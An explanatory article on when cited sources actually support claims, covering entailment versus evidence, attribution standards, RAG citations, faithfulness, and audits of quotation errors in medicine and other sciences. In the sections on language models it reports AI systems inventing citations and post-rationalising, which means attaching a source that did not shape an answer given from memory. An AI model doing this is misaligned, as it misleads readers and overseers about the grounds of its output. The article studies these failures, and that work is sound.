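# When cited evidence does not support the claim: citation and entailment in science and in language models

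## What it means for a cited source to support a claim

A citation is a reference in one text to another, such as a numbered note in a journal article, a case name in a legal brief, or a link after a sentence in a chatbot's answer. Writers cite for several purposes. The most familiar is to back a statement, so that a reader who doubts it can check the source. Sometimes the source is real and on the right subject but does not support the statement. Physicians, lawyers and librarians knew about this problem long before it appeared in the answers of AI systems.

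Suppose an article on stroke prevention cites a source for the sentence "Zelcorin halves the risk of stroke." Zelcorin is an invented drug. A reader who looks up the source might find any of these six things.

- A phantom paper. The journal exists, but it never printed an article with that title.
- A dosing study. Researchers measured how fast healthy volunteers clear zelcorin from the blood. Nobody counted strokes.
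- A modest trial. Of 2,000 patients on zelcorin, 68 had a stroke, against 80 of 2,000 on a dummy pill, a reduction of 15 percent.
- An adverse trial. The same design gave 96 strokes on zelcorin against 80 on the dummy pill.
- A review article. It contains the sentence "zelcorin halves the risk of stroke", a reference to some other paper, and no data of its own.
- A positive trial. There were 40 strokes on zelcorin against 80, and the investigators conclude in so many words that the drug halves the risk.

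A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that a citation is meant to back, such as the sentence about zelcorin. The source is whatever the writer cites for the claim, which may be a document, a passage or an earlier statement in the same text. A source supports a claim if it gives good reason to accept the claim, and a writer who cites a source promises that it does.

The phantom paper does not exist, so it cannot support a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a study of legal citations, separates fabrication, where the cited authority does not exist, from misrepresentation, where it exists but does not back the proposition. A database lookup catches most fabrications. The dosing study, the modest trial and the adverse trial would all pass a lookup, and someone has to read them to see that they do not support the claims they are cited for.

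These sources fail to support the claim in different ways. The dosing study is not evidence for or against it. The modest trial is good evidence for a weaker claim, and the citation would be honest if the writer changed "halves" to "reduces". The adverse trial is a reason to reject the claim. A yes-or-no verdict treats these cases alike, which is why *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) graded the citations of AI search tools on a five-level scale. The scale was meant to catch intermediate cases, where a claim drops a critical qualifier, reverses the direction of a finding or relies on a tangential remark.

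Anyone who read the review article would conclude that zelcorin halves the risk of stroke, because the article states it. Researchers in language technology call this relation textual entailment, meaning that a typical reader of the source would infer that the claim is most likely true. (Entailment proper is stricter, and holds only where the claim cannot be false if the source is true.) The review article and the positive trial both textually entail the claim, but the review adds no evidence. Any reason it gives for believing the claim comes from the paper it cites, and if that paper is the modest trial, the review's own citation does not support the claim.

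### What citations are for

Many citations are not meant to support a claim. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) defined 23 relationships that authors and publishers can use to label citations in a form that software can read. Some are factual, such as "uses data from" and "obtains background from". Others are rhetorical, and Shotton sorted these into positive ("confirms", "credits", "extends"), negative ("corrects", "disagrees with", "refutes") and neutral ("discusses", "reviews"). A citation can have several labels.

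The vocabulary has since grown to more than forty ways of citing, and SPAR Ontologies' *Object Properties* gives a sample sentence for most of them. "Galileo was the first to observe Jupiter's satellites" is an example of giving credit. There are also labels for recommending a book, retracting one's own earlier statement and ridiculing a claim. The sample for ridicule responds to Galileo's statement that the Earth moves with "where is it going?" The label "supports" is easy to misread. Working notes at W3C, the web's standards body, define it to mean that the *citing* work supports the cited one. With zelcorin, the question is whether the cited work supports the citing one, and the label for that relation is "obtains support from".

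Estimates of how many citations are meant to support a claim vary greatly with the definition of support. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort citing sentences by intent in 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology. The model labelled 21 percent as supporting, 19 percent as contrasting and 60 percent as merely mentioning. In two collections of American legal documents, Verma put 69 to 70 percent of citations in a "substantive" class, where the writer asserts a legal rule and cites a case as its basis. The rest traced a case's path through the courts or supplied background, comparison or contrary authority.

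The two figures measure different things, though lawyers may well rely on their sources more than computer scientists do. Liu and colleagues count a citation as supporting if the cited work agrees with the citing paper's own claims or approach. A citation that fails this test may still be attached to a claim that its source should support. The sentence about Jupiter's satellites would probably count as a mention, but a reader who opened the source and found nothing about satellites would have cause for complaint. The share of citations whose sources should support a claim is therefore likely a good deal higher than 21 percent. A source has the least to support when an author only lists it as related, without further comment. Chubin and Moitra called such citations "perfunctory" in a 1975 scheme, which *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reproduces.

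American legal writing partly remedies this problem by labelling citations with their function. *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a Georgetown Law handout (Miller, 2026), describes these labels, which are called "signals". A citation with no signal means that the source directly supports the proposition. "See" means that the support is clear but requires a small inference. "Cf." means that the source supports a different proposition, but one similar enough to help by analogy. Miller's example is a claim about broken legs that cites a ruling about a broken arm. "Contra" introduces a source that contradicts the proposition, and "see generally" introduces background.

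In this notation, a writer would cite the positive trial with no signal, the adverse trial after "contra" and the dosing study after "see generally". The modest trial might just qualify for "cf.", with the 15 percent disclosed in a parenthesis. Most scientific papers and chatbots have no comparable signals. They use the same small number or link in every case, so the reader must work out from the sentence how the source relates to the claim.

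### The "according to" test

Even when a citation is clearly meant to support a claim, two careful people can disagree about whether it does. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard for settling such cases, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim *s* is attributable to *P*, the part of the source that the system points to, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*."

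Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what *s* is. In Rashkin and colleagues' running example, a user asks a dialogue system about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". A reader can't check that sentence on its own, because it doesn't say who "he" is or when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues therefore require a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time of speaking. Filled out from the conversation, the reply becomes the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. They call this version an explicature and apply the test to it.

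Now suppose that *P* is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, so the reader has to subtract the years and notice that his birthday had already passed by November. Rashkin and colleagues still accept the claim about his age as attributable, so the test allows for some reasoning.

It is less clear how much reasoning is allowed between the source and the claim. Another of their examples pairs the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) with the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that those three films make up the trilogy, and people differ in what they know. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the "generic hearer" is an idealisation; real annotators bring their own culture and expertise.

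In their human studies, they split the task into two steps. Annotators first saw the system's output without the source and said whether they could interpret it, because people who have the source in front of them tend to fill in gaps charitably. They then saw the source and said whether it supported *all* of the information in the output. Annotators had to mark an output "not fully attributable" if it had misleading wording, missing context or even a slight change of detail. Five annotators judged each example, and the majority view decided the result.

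The modest trial does not support the claim under these rules, because "halves" changes a detail. The positive trial may not support it either, depending on how one fills in what the claim leaves unstated. If all 4,000 patients had already had one stroke, the trial supports a claim about people like them, and an article addressed to healthy readers has left out that qualifier.

The review article passes, however, because "According to the review, zelcorin halves the risk of stroke" is accurate. A fraudulent trial or an advertisement that made the same claim would pass too. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the claim and the quality of the source to other measures. Seo and colleagues later built one such measure, a separate score for whether a type of source suits the subject, because a personal blog may be adequate for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Attribution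 is therefore weaker than support, since it establishes that the claim follows from what the source says but not whether the source is a good reason to believe it.

### Language models as writers and as checkers

Rashkin and colleagues had language models in mind. These programs learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They can produce references the same way, which is how they come to cite papers that do not exist. Verma starts with a 2023 case in which a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys for filing a brief with citations invented by ChatGPT.

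Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common remedy. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages before it writes its answer. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, point out that standard RAG does not supply citations by itself, so developers have to add a way to produce them. Other systems write the answer first and then search for sources.

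A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Its steps can also cite sources. For example, the step "The trial had 40 strokes against 80, so the risk fell by half" cites a document for the numbers, and a later step may cite that step.

An entailment checker is a program, usually another language model, that judges whether a source supports a claim. Many papers call it a verifier or a judge. Its instructions can be short. In one prompt from *FaithLens* (2025), the model receives a document, a claim and a draft explanation, and must answer "Yes" only if "all information presented in the claim is substantiated by the document". Researchers use the verdicts of a checker or a human panel to calculate an unsupported-citation rate, the share of claim and source pairs judged unsupported, which means little unless they also report who or what did the judging.

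A training reward is a score that a training program gives to a model's output and uses to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The *FaithLens* prompt is designed to compute such a reward. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) also used judgements about single reasoning steps to train a model. A reward is one kind of oversight signal, which is any measurement that people or automated systems use to decide whether to trust, correct or reward a model's work.

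### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

Papers on all of this lean heavily on the word "faithfulness", and they use it for three different things.

In research on automatic summaries, a summary is faithful if the input document supports it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, but allows paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document.

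In research on explaining models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that had nothing to do with how the program reached it. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

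Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Suppose a model learned during training that zelcorin halves the risk of stroke, answered from memory, and then cited the positive trial because it agreed. A researcher on summaries would call that answer faithful, but Wallat and colleagues would not, because the trial did not influence it. They call what the model did post-rationalisation, which means attaching a source or reason to an answer that was reached without it.

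Pham and colleagues distinguish "context faithfulness" from "process faithfulness" and note that, conversely, a reasoning step can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still contradict the document the model was given. Two papers that each report 90 percent faithfulness may therefore have measured unrelated things. It is safer to use "support" only for the relation between source and claim, however the claim was produced, and "causal reliance" for cases where the cited source or stated reason influenced the output.

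## How entailment differs from evidence and from relevance

Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, illustrates the difference between entailment and evidence with two random draws from an ordinary pack of 52 cards. If we learn that the first card is the ace of spades, it must be a spade. Learning that the second card is a ten or a jack makes it more likely to be a face card (a jack, queen or king), but doesn't guarantee it.

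A source entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation in which the source is true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom Fitelson quotes, described this as one statement's "range", the set of situations that would make it true, lying inside another's. For example, drawing the ace of spades entails drawing a spade, because the one way of drawing the ace is among the thirteen ways of drawing a spade.

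A source gives evidential support to a claim if it makes the claim more probable. If E is what the source says and H is the claim, then E supports H if P(H|E), the probability of H given that E is true, is greater than P(H), the probability of H before taking E into account. Suppose someone draws a card from a standard deck, a source reports that it is a ten or a jack, and the claim is that it is a face card. Twelve of the 52 cards are face cards, so the claim starts with a probability of about 23 percent. Four of the eight tens and jacks are face cards, so the report raises the probability to 50 percent.

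A reader can judge an entailment from the two statements and the meanings of their words alone. Judging evidential support also requires knowing how the evidence was produced. If the dealer had secretly removed the jacks, the report "a ten or a jack" would rule out a face card, but nobody could tell this from its wording. Fitelson therefore requires anyone inferring evidential support to know that their probabilities correctly describe the process that produced the evidence. In the positive trial of zelcorin, any reader can see that 40 is half of 80. But to conclude that the drug prevented the other 40 strokes, the reader must also know whether the investigators assigned patients at random or gave the drug to the healthiest ones.

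### Evidence that does not entail

Imagine that one in ten drugs like zelcorin prevents strokes, and that a small pilot trial comes out positive for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. The ratio of these two figures, 4, is the likelihood ratio: a positive result is four times as probable if the drug works as if it does not. Of 1,000 such drugs, 100 work and 80 of those have a positive pilot. The other 900 produce 180 positive pilots by luck. So 80 of the 260 drugs with positive pilots work, or about 31 percent. (The shortcut is to multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 4, which gives 4 to 9.)

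The pilot is good evidence because it triples the probability that the drug works, but the drug still probably doesn't work. Carnap distinguished firmness, the probability of H given E (here 31 percent), from increase in firmness, the amount by which E raises the probability of H (here 21 percentage points). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a positive test for a very rare disease, which makes the patient more likely to have the disease, though still probably healthy.

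A claim can also be highly probable given a source that adds no support for it. Given zelcorin's dosing study, Paris is very probably in France, but the study doesn't change that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more troubling case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming the father's guilt, and would have taken a denial as confirming it too, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into silence. If guilt is probable enough to begin with, it can remain probable after either answer, but a report and its denial can't both *raise* the probability. Likewise, a writer who would have cited the opposite result for the same claim is not using the result as evidence.

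A citation after an unqualified claim seems to imply both that the claim is well supported and that the cited source adds to that support. It would be fair to cite a pilot trial for "A pilot trial suggests that zelcorin prevents strokes", but citing the same trial for "Zelcorin prevents strokes" would mislead most readers.

### Entailment that is not evidence

A source can entail a claim and still give no reason to believe it, even though entailment looks like the best support a source could give. If a source's statement E is consistent and entails a claim H that was in doubt, the probability of H rises to 1 given E.

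A source that contradicts itself logically entails every statement, including irrelevant ones. Logicians call this explosion. Suppose a trial report states on one page that the trial enrolled 2,000 patients and on another that it did not. The first statement entails that the trial enrolled 2,000 patients *or* the Moon is made of cheese, since an "or" sentence needs only one true half. The second statement rules out the first half, so it follows that the Moon is made of cheese. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, noted that on his account a contradictory report confirms every sentence, and saw no important reason to exclude such reports. Textual entailment avoids the problem because it depends on what a typical reader would conclude, and no typical reader would conclude that the Moon is made of cheese. The problem does matter for programs that check reasoning steps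 with formal logic.

A claim may also be true whatever the facts, in which case every source entails it, even an irrelevant one. "Zelcorin either halves the risk of stroke or does not" follows from the dosing study and the adverse trial, but also from a telephone directory. According to *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, Carnap assigned logical truths the maximum degree of confirmation whatever the evidence. On his account, then, no source can add support to such a claim.

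Finally, the source may be false. A fabricated trial report entails claims about patients who never existed. If E entails H, then H is at least as probable as E, but the entailment guarantees nothing more. So if a reader gives a report a 5 percent chance of being accurate, entailment guarantees only that the claims the report entails are at least 5 percent probable. They may be more probable for other reasons.

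### Sharing a subject

People also call a source "relevant" when it is merely about the same subject as the claim. The philosopher George Bowles instead defines one statement as relevant to another if, considering only the two of them, the probability of the second given the first is above or below one half. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out relevance based on a shared subject.

A text can be relevant in one sense but not the other. The dosing study is about zelcorin, but it barely changes the probability that the drug halves the risk of stroke. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a description of spots on a telescopic image may share no vocabulary with Newton's law of gravitation, which concerns forces, masses and distances. Such observations were nevertheless crucial evidence for the law. Anyone who judges support by shared words would accept the dosing study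 and reject the telescopic observations.

Subject matter may still play some part in evidence. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that the usual rule for revising probabilities ignores *how* a statement came to be true. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin, and we learn that at least one landed heads. If the coins fall behind a curtain and we learn this from a sign, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. If we see one of the coins land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other falls out of sight, the probability is 1/2. A more conventional response counts how we learned about the heads as part of the evidence. Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with that, but prefers his own rule. On either view, what a source states may not be enough to determine how strongly it supports a claim.

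### Idle premises

An idle premise is a cited fact that one can remove without weakening the case for the conclusion. Consider this argument: "In the trial, 40 patients had strokes on zelcorin and 80 had strokes on placebo. The patients came from eleven Norwegian hospitals. So half as many patients had strokes on zelcorin." The conclusion follows from the first sentence alone, so the sentence about the hospitals is an idle premise.

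One can test whether an argument needs a premise by removing it. In a deductive argument, the test is whether the remaining premises still entail the conclusion. In an argument from evidence, it is whether the conclusion becomes less probable. Checking the argument as a whole will not reveal an unnecessary premise, because entailment is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never breaks it. A writer can therefore pad a valid argument with any number of references without making it invalid.

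When premises overlap, one should delete a single premise and then test the rest again. If two sentences report the same result from the same trial, each looks idle while the other is present, but deleting both destroys the argument. Suppose instead that the reports come from two independent trials, and that each entails the claim and has a 90 percent chance of being accurate. Deleting one leaves the entailment intact, but neither is idle, because having both raises the chance that at least one is accurate from 90 to 99 percent.

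Facts already known raise a further difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had long known of an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. If the evidence E is already certain, then P(E) is 1 and P(H|E) equals P(H), so the orbit apparently gave Einstein's theory no support, which is absurd. One response in the Stanford Encyclopedia is to ask what a person would have believed had she not known about the orbit, which amounts to applying the deletion test to her beliefs.

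### Claims with an unsupported part

A claim can also contain padding. Let H be "every pill in this batch contains the full dose" and let E be "the pill the inspector tested contains the full dose". H entails E. Suppose P(H) is 0.2 and P(E) is 0.5. Since E is true whenever H is, P(H|E) is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, so the inspector's result doubles the probability of H.

Now let X be "the manufacturer opened in an even-numbered year", which has a probability of 0.5 and no connection to pills. The combined claim "H and X" starts with a probability of 0.1. It also entails E, so the same division raises its probability to 0.2. The inspector's result has doubled the probability of a claim that is partly about the year the manufacturer opened.

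This is the problem of irrelevant conjunction. It first arose for hypothetico-deductive accounts of science, on which evidence confirms any hypothesis that entails it. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, complain that on such accounts the irrelevant conjunct X gets "a free confirmational ride".

It is tempting to go further and conclude that the inspector's result supports X itself, since X follows from "H and X". Hempel showed where that leads. He proposed several conditions that any definition of confirmation should meet, including these:

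- The entailment condition: an observation report confirms every statement that it entails.
- The special consequence condition: if a report confirms a hypothesis, it confirms everything that follows from the hypothesis.
- The consistency condition: a consistent report is compatible with all the hypotheses it confirms, taken together. It therefore can't confirm two that contradict each other.

Hempel then considered adding a converse rule, that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. Suppose the report is "*a* is a raven". The report entails itself, so it confirms itself. By the converse rule, it also confirms the stronger statement "*a* is a raven and Hooke's law holds". By the special consequence condition, it then confirms Hooke's law, which is about springs. The same steps would let any report confirm any hypothesis, so Hempel rejected the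 converse rule.

In probability theory, the argument fails at a different step. If support means an increase in probability, the special consequence condition is false. Learning that a card drawn from a pack is red raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/26. "The card is an ace" follows from "the card is the ace of hearts", but its probability stays at 1/13. The consistency condition also fails, because learning that the card is red raises the probability of hearts and of diamonds. Firmness comes closer to what Hempel wanted. If we count a hypothesis as confirmed when it is more likely than not, the special consequence condition holds, and no report can confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. Larger sets of confirmed hypotheses can still be inconsistent. For a card drawn at random, "not a heart", "not a diamond", "not a club" and "not a spade" each have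 a probability of 3/4, but they can't all be true.

So the inspector's result leaves X at 0.5, where it started. In a trail of citations, a source may likewise support a claim but give no support to a further statement that the claim entails.

E still doubles the probability of "H and X". Hawthorne and Fitelson reply that E supports "H and X" less than it supports H. They call X irrelevant if, once we assume H, adding X doesn't change the probability of E. Whether E then supports "H and X" less than it supports H depends on how one measures support.

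| | H | H and X |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before E | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability after E | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.67 | 2.25 |

H scores higher than the padded claim on the difference and on the likelihood ratio, and the two tie on the plain ratio. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that this holds generally. For example, the padded claim's increase in probability always equals H's increase multiplied by the probability of X given H, which is 0.5 here.

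Maher objects in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* that replies of this kind don't work for every measure and only "soften the impact" of the conflict with intuition. The objection seems right for citations. A reader who looks up a source for "H and X" and finds nothing about X is not helped by learning that the source supports the whole sentence less strongly than it supports H alone. The remedy is to split the sentence and test each part, or to require, as Rashkin and colleagues did, that the source support all of the information in the claim.

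### Warrants and total evidence

Few sources entail the claims they accompany without a further assumption, usually unstated, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant. His model has other parts, which the positive trial can illustrate. The grounds are the counts of 40 and 80 strokes among patients who had already had one, and the claim is that zelcorin halves the risk for people in general. The warrant is that the drug works equally well in people who have never had a stroke. Backing for the warrant might be a laboratory study showing that first and later strokes begin with the same sort of clot. A qualifier would be "probably", and a rebuttal would be "unless first strokes have different causes".

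A writer can always turn weak evidence into entailment by adding a strong enough warrant. "If the trial came out this way, then zelcorin halves the risk for everyone" is one such warrant, and an equally sweeping premise would make the dosing study entail the same conclusion. The doubt then moves from the inference to the warrant. When a citation seems to need a warrant, the important question is whether the warrant is credible in its own right, which a reader can't judge until someone has written it down.

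Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, built on Toulmin's model to represent biomedical papers in a form that software can read. They found that existing formats recorded a paper's statements but not the data and methods behind them, and that two of the formats cited whole publications, so readers had to search for the relevant passage. Their format links each claim through "support" relations to other claims and eventually to data and methods. One of their examples is the statement that mosquitoes transmit malaria. Today it can be stated without evidence, but in the late nineteenth century the question was open, and malaria researchers would have had no reason to believe the statement without the evidence.

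Even with a good warrant and an accurate source, a writer can mislead readers by leaving out other evidence. The positive pilot trial raised the probability that a drug works from 10 to 31 percent. Suppose a larger, independent trial then finds no benefit, a result eight times as probable if the drug is useless as if it works. The odds that the drug works fall from 4:9 to 1:18, and the probability to about 5 percent, lower than before either trial. An article that cites only the pilot can report it accurately and still leave readers thinking the drug is more likely to work than the evidence suggests.

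Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, the probability of H given E is a reasonable degree of belief in H only for someone whose total relevant evidence is E. Entailment needs no such rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never undoes it. The pilot report entails that the pilot was positive no matter how many other trials there are. A checker that compares each claim only with its own source will therefore pass every sentence of an article that cites selectively, as authors in some fields have done.

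Fitelson doubts that the requirement is clear. He says he doesn't know what it would mean to know E "and nothing else", since anyone who knows E can work out what follows from it. For citations, a looser version is probably enough. Authors can't cite everything, but they should mention any result they know of that would change the reader's mind.

### Labels for kinds of support

A reader learns little from the label "supported" or "grounded" if support can take so many forms. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes replacing this single label with a set of labels for the ways an answer can relate to its source. The provisional list has direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction (reasoning from evidence to a conclusion the evidence does not guarantee) and support that depends on additional assumptions.

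Sarkar and colleagues gave four commercial AI systems a short report about an invented company, Acme, and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One system repeated the figure, $847.2 million. Another quoted it with the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth changed the report's "total revenue" to "revenue", a small change that assumes the user meant total revenue. All four answers would pass a yes-or-no check of whether the report supports them. A question such as "Is Acme doing well?" is harder, because an answer has to assume some standard for doing well, and the report doesn't supply one. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a reader who sees "supported" beside such an answer won't ask how it is supported.

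This is so far only a proposal. Sarkar and colleagues plan to collect candidate labels from earlier research, keep those that trained annotators can tell apart and readers find useful, and then test how well people and models apply them. This will be difficult because almost any inference relies on some unstated premise, or warrant, as they acknowledge. The category for additional assumptions could therefore include most of the cases meant for the other categories. Even answering "Did an animal sit on the mat?" from a text about a cat requires the assumption that a cat is an animal.

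The labels also don't show whether the source is reliable. A sentence copied from the review article on zelcorin would be labeled "direct quotation", which seems to need the least checking. When several passages bear on one statement and some count against it, Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether to show the conflict as a separate label, attach it to the passages as a group, or have the model explain it in the answer.

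## How often scientific papers misstate the sources they cite

Medical researchers have audited one another's citations since at least 1985, when De Lacey, Record and Wade checked 300 references in medical journals and found that 15 percent misreported the source. Dozens of teams have since done similar audits. In this field, a "citation error" is a mistake in the bibliographic details, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number. A "quotation error" is a statement, with or without quotation marks, that misrepresents the source it cites.

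### Checking citations by hand

Most studies start with a few journals in the researchers' own specialty, since an outsider would miss many mismatches. The researchers draw references at random, obtain the sources, and find the sentences that cite them. In the better studies, two people independently compare each claim with its source, then settle disagreements by discussion.

Researchers who check citations grade the errors they find. A major error is a claim that the cited source contradicts, does not substantiate or does not address. De Lacey's team found a statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, cited to sources that never mentioned the syndrome. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) reprints another example. An article said that its human subjects' blood lead levels were too low to be associated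 with kidney failure, but its source was a study of rats whose kidney trouble had persisted after their lead levels fell to normal.

A minor error does not change the main point. One article in De Lacey's sample, for example, referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The line between major and minor is not always so clear. Mogull counts as minor the claim that a study found no link between blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) and cancer, when the study had looked only at breast cancer, but a reader worried about lung cancer might consider that error major.

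Many studies also count secondary citations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source. Citing the review article on zelcorin for such a finding would be an example.

### The rate in medicine

In the largest summary of this work, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors made up 8.0 percent of quotations, minor errors 7.8 percent and secondary citations 5.3 percent. These don't add up to 16.9 because not every study reported every category. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots can have caused few of these errors.

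The confidence interval describes the average across studies, but individual studies vary widely. Baethge and Jergas also give a prediction interval of 5 to 46 percent, the range in which the result of a new study of the same kind would be expected to fall. The 16.9 percent average is therefore not a reliable estimate for any particular journal.

Some of that spread seems to come from the journals themselves. Mogull compared two audits of orthopaedic journals that found error rates of 34.2 and 17.9 percent. The two journals included in both audits had similar rates in each (22.8 and 20.0 percent for one journal, 15.8 and 16.2 percent for the other). The teams had apparently applied similar standards to different material.

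Ten years earlier, the same two authors had put the total much higher, at 25.4 percent, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Nearly all of the drop comes from a change in the denominator, so it is little evidence that authors have become more careful.

An article often cites the same reference several times. Suppose it lists 100 references and cites them in 160 statements, 24 of which are wrong. Dividing the errors by the number of references gives an error rate of 24 percent, while dividing by the number of statements gives 15 percent. Most of the older studies divided by references. Mogull pointed out that the result is not a true percentage, because the errors are counted in statements but divided by references. He found an average of 1.66 statements per reference in the four studies that reported both numbers, and used this ratio to estimate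 the number of statements in the others. Baethge and Jergas took the same approach in 2025 with a ratio of 1.56. When they applied it to the 28 studies from their 2015 paper, the error rate fell from 25.4 percent to 17.0 percent.

| Analysis | Studies | Errors divided by | Secondary citations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | mostly references | included if reported | 25.4% |
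| The same studies, recalculated in 2025 | 28 | quotations | included if reported | 17.0% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | quotations | counted separately | 14.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | quotations | included if reported | 16.9% |

The new method may overcorrect. It in effect assumes that raters checked every quotation of a reference, but Mogull found that many studies recorded only one verdict per reference, so any further errors went uncounted. The error rate was 12.7 percent in the 22 studies whose denominators Baethge and Jergas had to estimate, compared with 21.5 percent in the other 24. Without the adjustment, the rate in the 22 studies would have been about 20 percent, close to that in the others. Baethge and Jergas call their estimate conservative partly for this reason, and the true average could well be nearer 20 percent than 17.

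They also report that error rates have not improved in forty years, though it is safer to say that nobody has detected an improvement. The estimated trend is almost exactly flat, but the interval around it is wide enough that the odds of an error could have fallen by roughly two thirds since 1984, or doubled.

Fewer studies have examined how much these errors matter. In a 2020 paper on psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21 percent of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the citing paper's message and 5 percent to be negligible, with most falling in between.

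### Are the raters too strict?

Baethge and Jergas accept that there is no gold standard for identifying quotation errors and that every verdict involves judgement. They defend the verdicts mainly on the grounds that raters tend to agree. Seven of the studies reported a kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and the average was 0.73. If two raters each flagged 17 of 100 quotations, a kappa of 0.73 would mean that they flagged about 13 of the same ones, compared with about 3 by chance.

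That is good agreement, though each rater still flagged about four problems that the other didn't. Most of these are probably minor. The one study in the 2015 review that calculated kappa separately for minor errors got only 0.26, so the rate of major errors deserves more trust than the total.

The examples in the published studies suggest that raters did not agree simply because both were too strict. Jergas and Baethge, for instance, checked sentences of the form "for a long time psychiatrists have debated" some question. Read literally, such a sentence needs a source about the history of the debate, but they accepted references that were merely examples of it. They concluded that most other teams were similarly lenient.

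*How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* reports a survey in which 2,648 authors each judged a real citation of their own work. They considered 16.6 percent of the citations inaccurate, almost the same figure as in the audits. People who answer such a survey may be unusually annoyed about how others cite them, and authors can be touchy about their own papers, but they know what they wrote. Only 11.3 percent said they had ever done anything about an inaccurate citation of their work.

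The other common objection is that a secondary citation is not an error if the review reports the finding correctly. Baethge and Jergas reply that readers who follow the reference do not find the claim in its original form, that the wrong people get the credit, and that secondary citations are themselves often inaccurate. In their 2015 paper, however, they accepted that many secondary citations are harmless and that a good systematic review can be more informative than any one of the trials in it.

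Excluding secondary citations lowers the measured error rate, but not enough to change the overall picture. When Jergas and Baethge removed them from the 2015 analysis wherever they could, the total error rate fell from 25.4 to 21.5 percent. Mogull's rate of 14.5 percent excludes nearly all secondary citations, which he counts separately at 10.4 percent.

### Other fields

Ecology and marine biology have a similar problem to medicine. *MyCites* (Hosseini, Eve and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit of 306 ecology citations. The source gave no support in 7.2 percent of them, and in another 11.1 percent it was open to a different reading, sometimes the opposite one. *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals* (Teixeira, Thomaz and colleagues, 2013) examined only citations of review papers. It classed 22 percent as inaccurate and another 15 percent as crediting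 the review's authors with other people's ideas. *One in four citations in marine biology papers is inappropriate* (Todd, Guest and colleagues, 2010) checked one randomly chosen citation from each of 198 papers and found clear support in 75.8 percent.

The biggest audit outside medicine is in psychology. Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), in *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, compared 3,347 claims from 89 articles in eight leading journals with the original findings. They rated 81.2 percent of the claims accurate, while 9.3 percent left out an important nuance and 9.5 percent completely mischaracterised the source.

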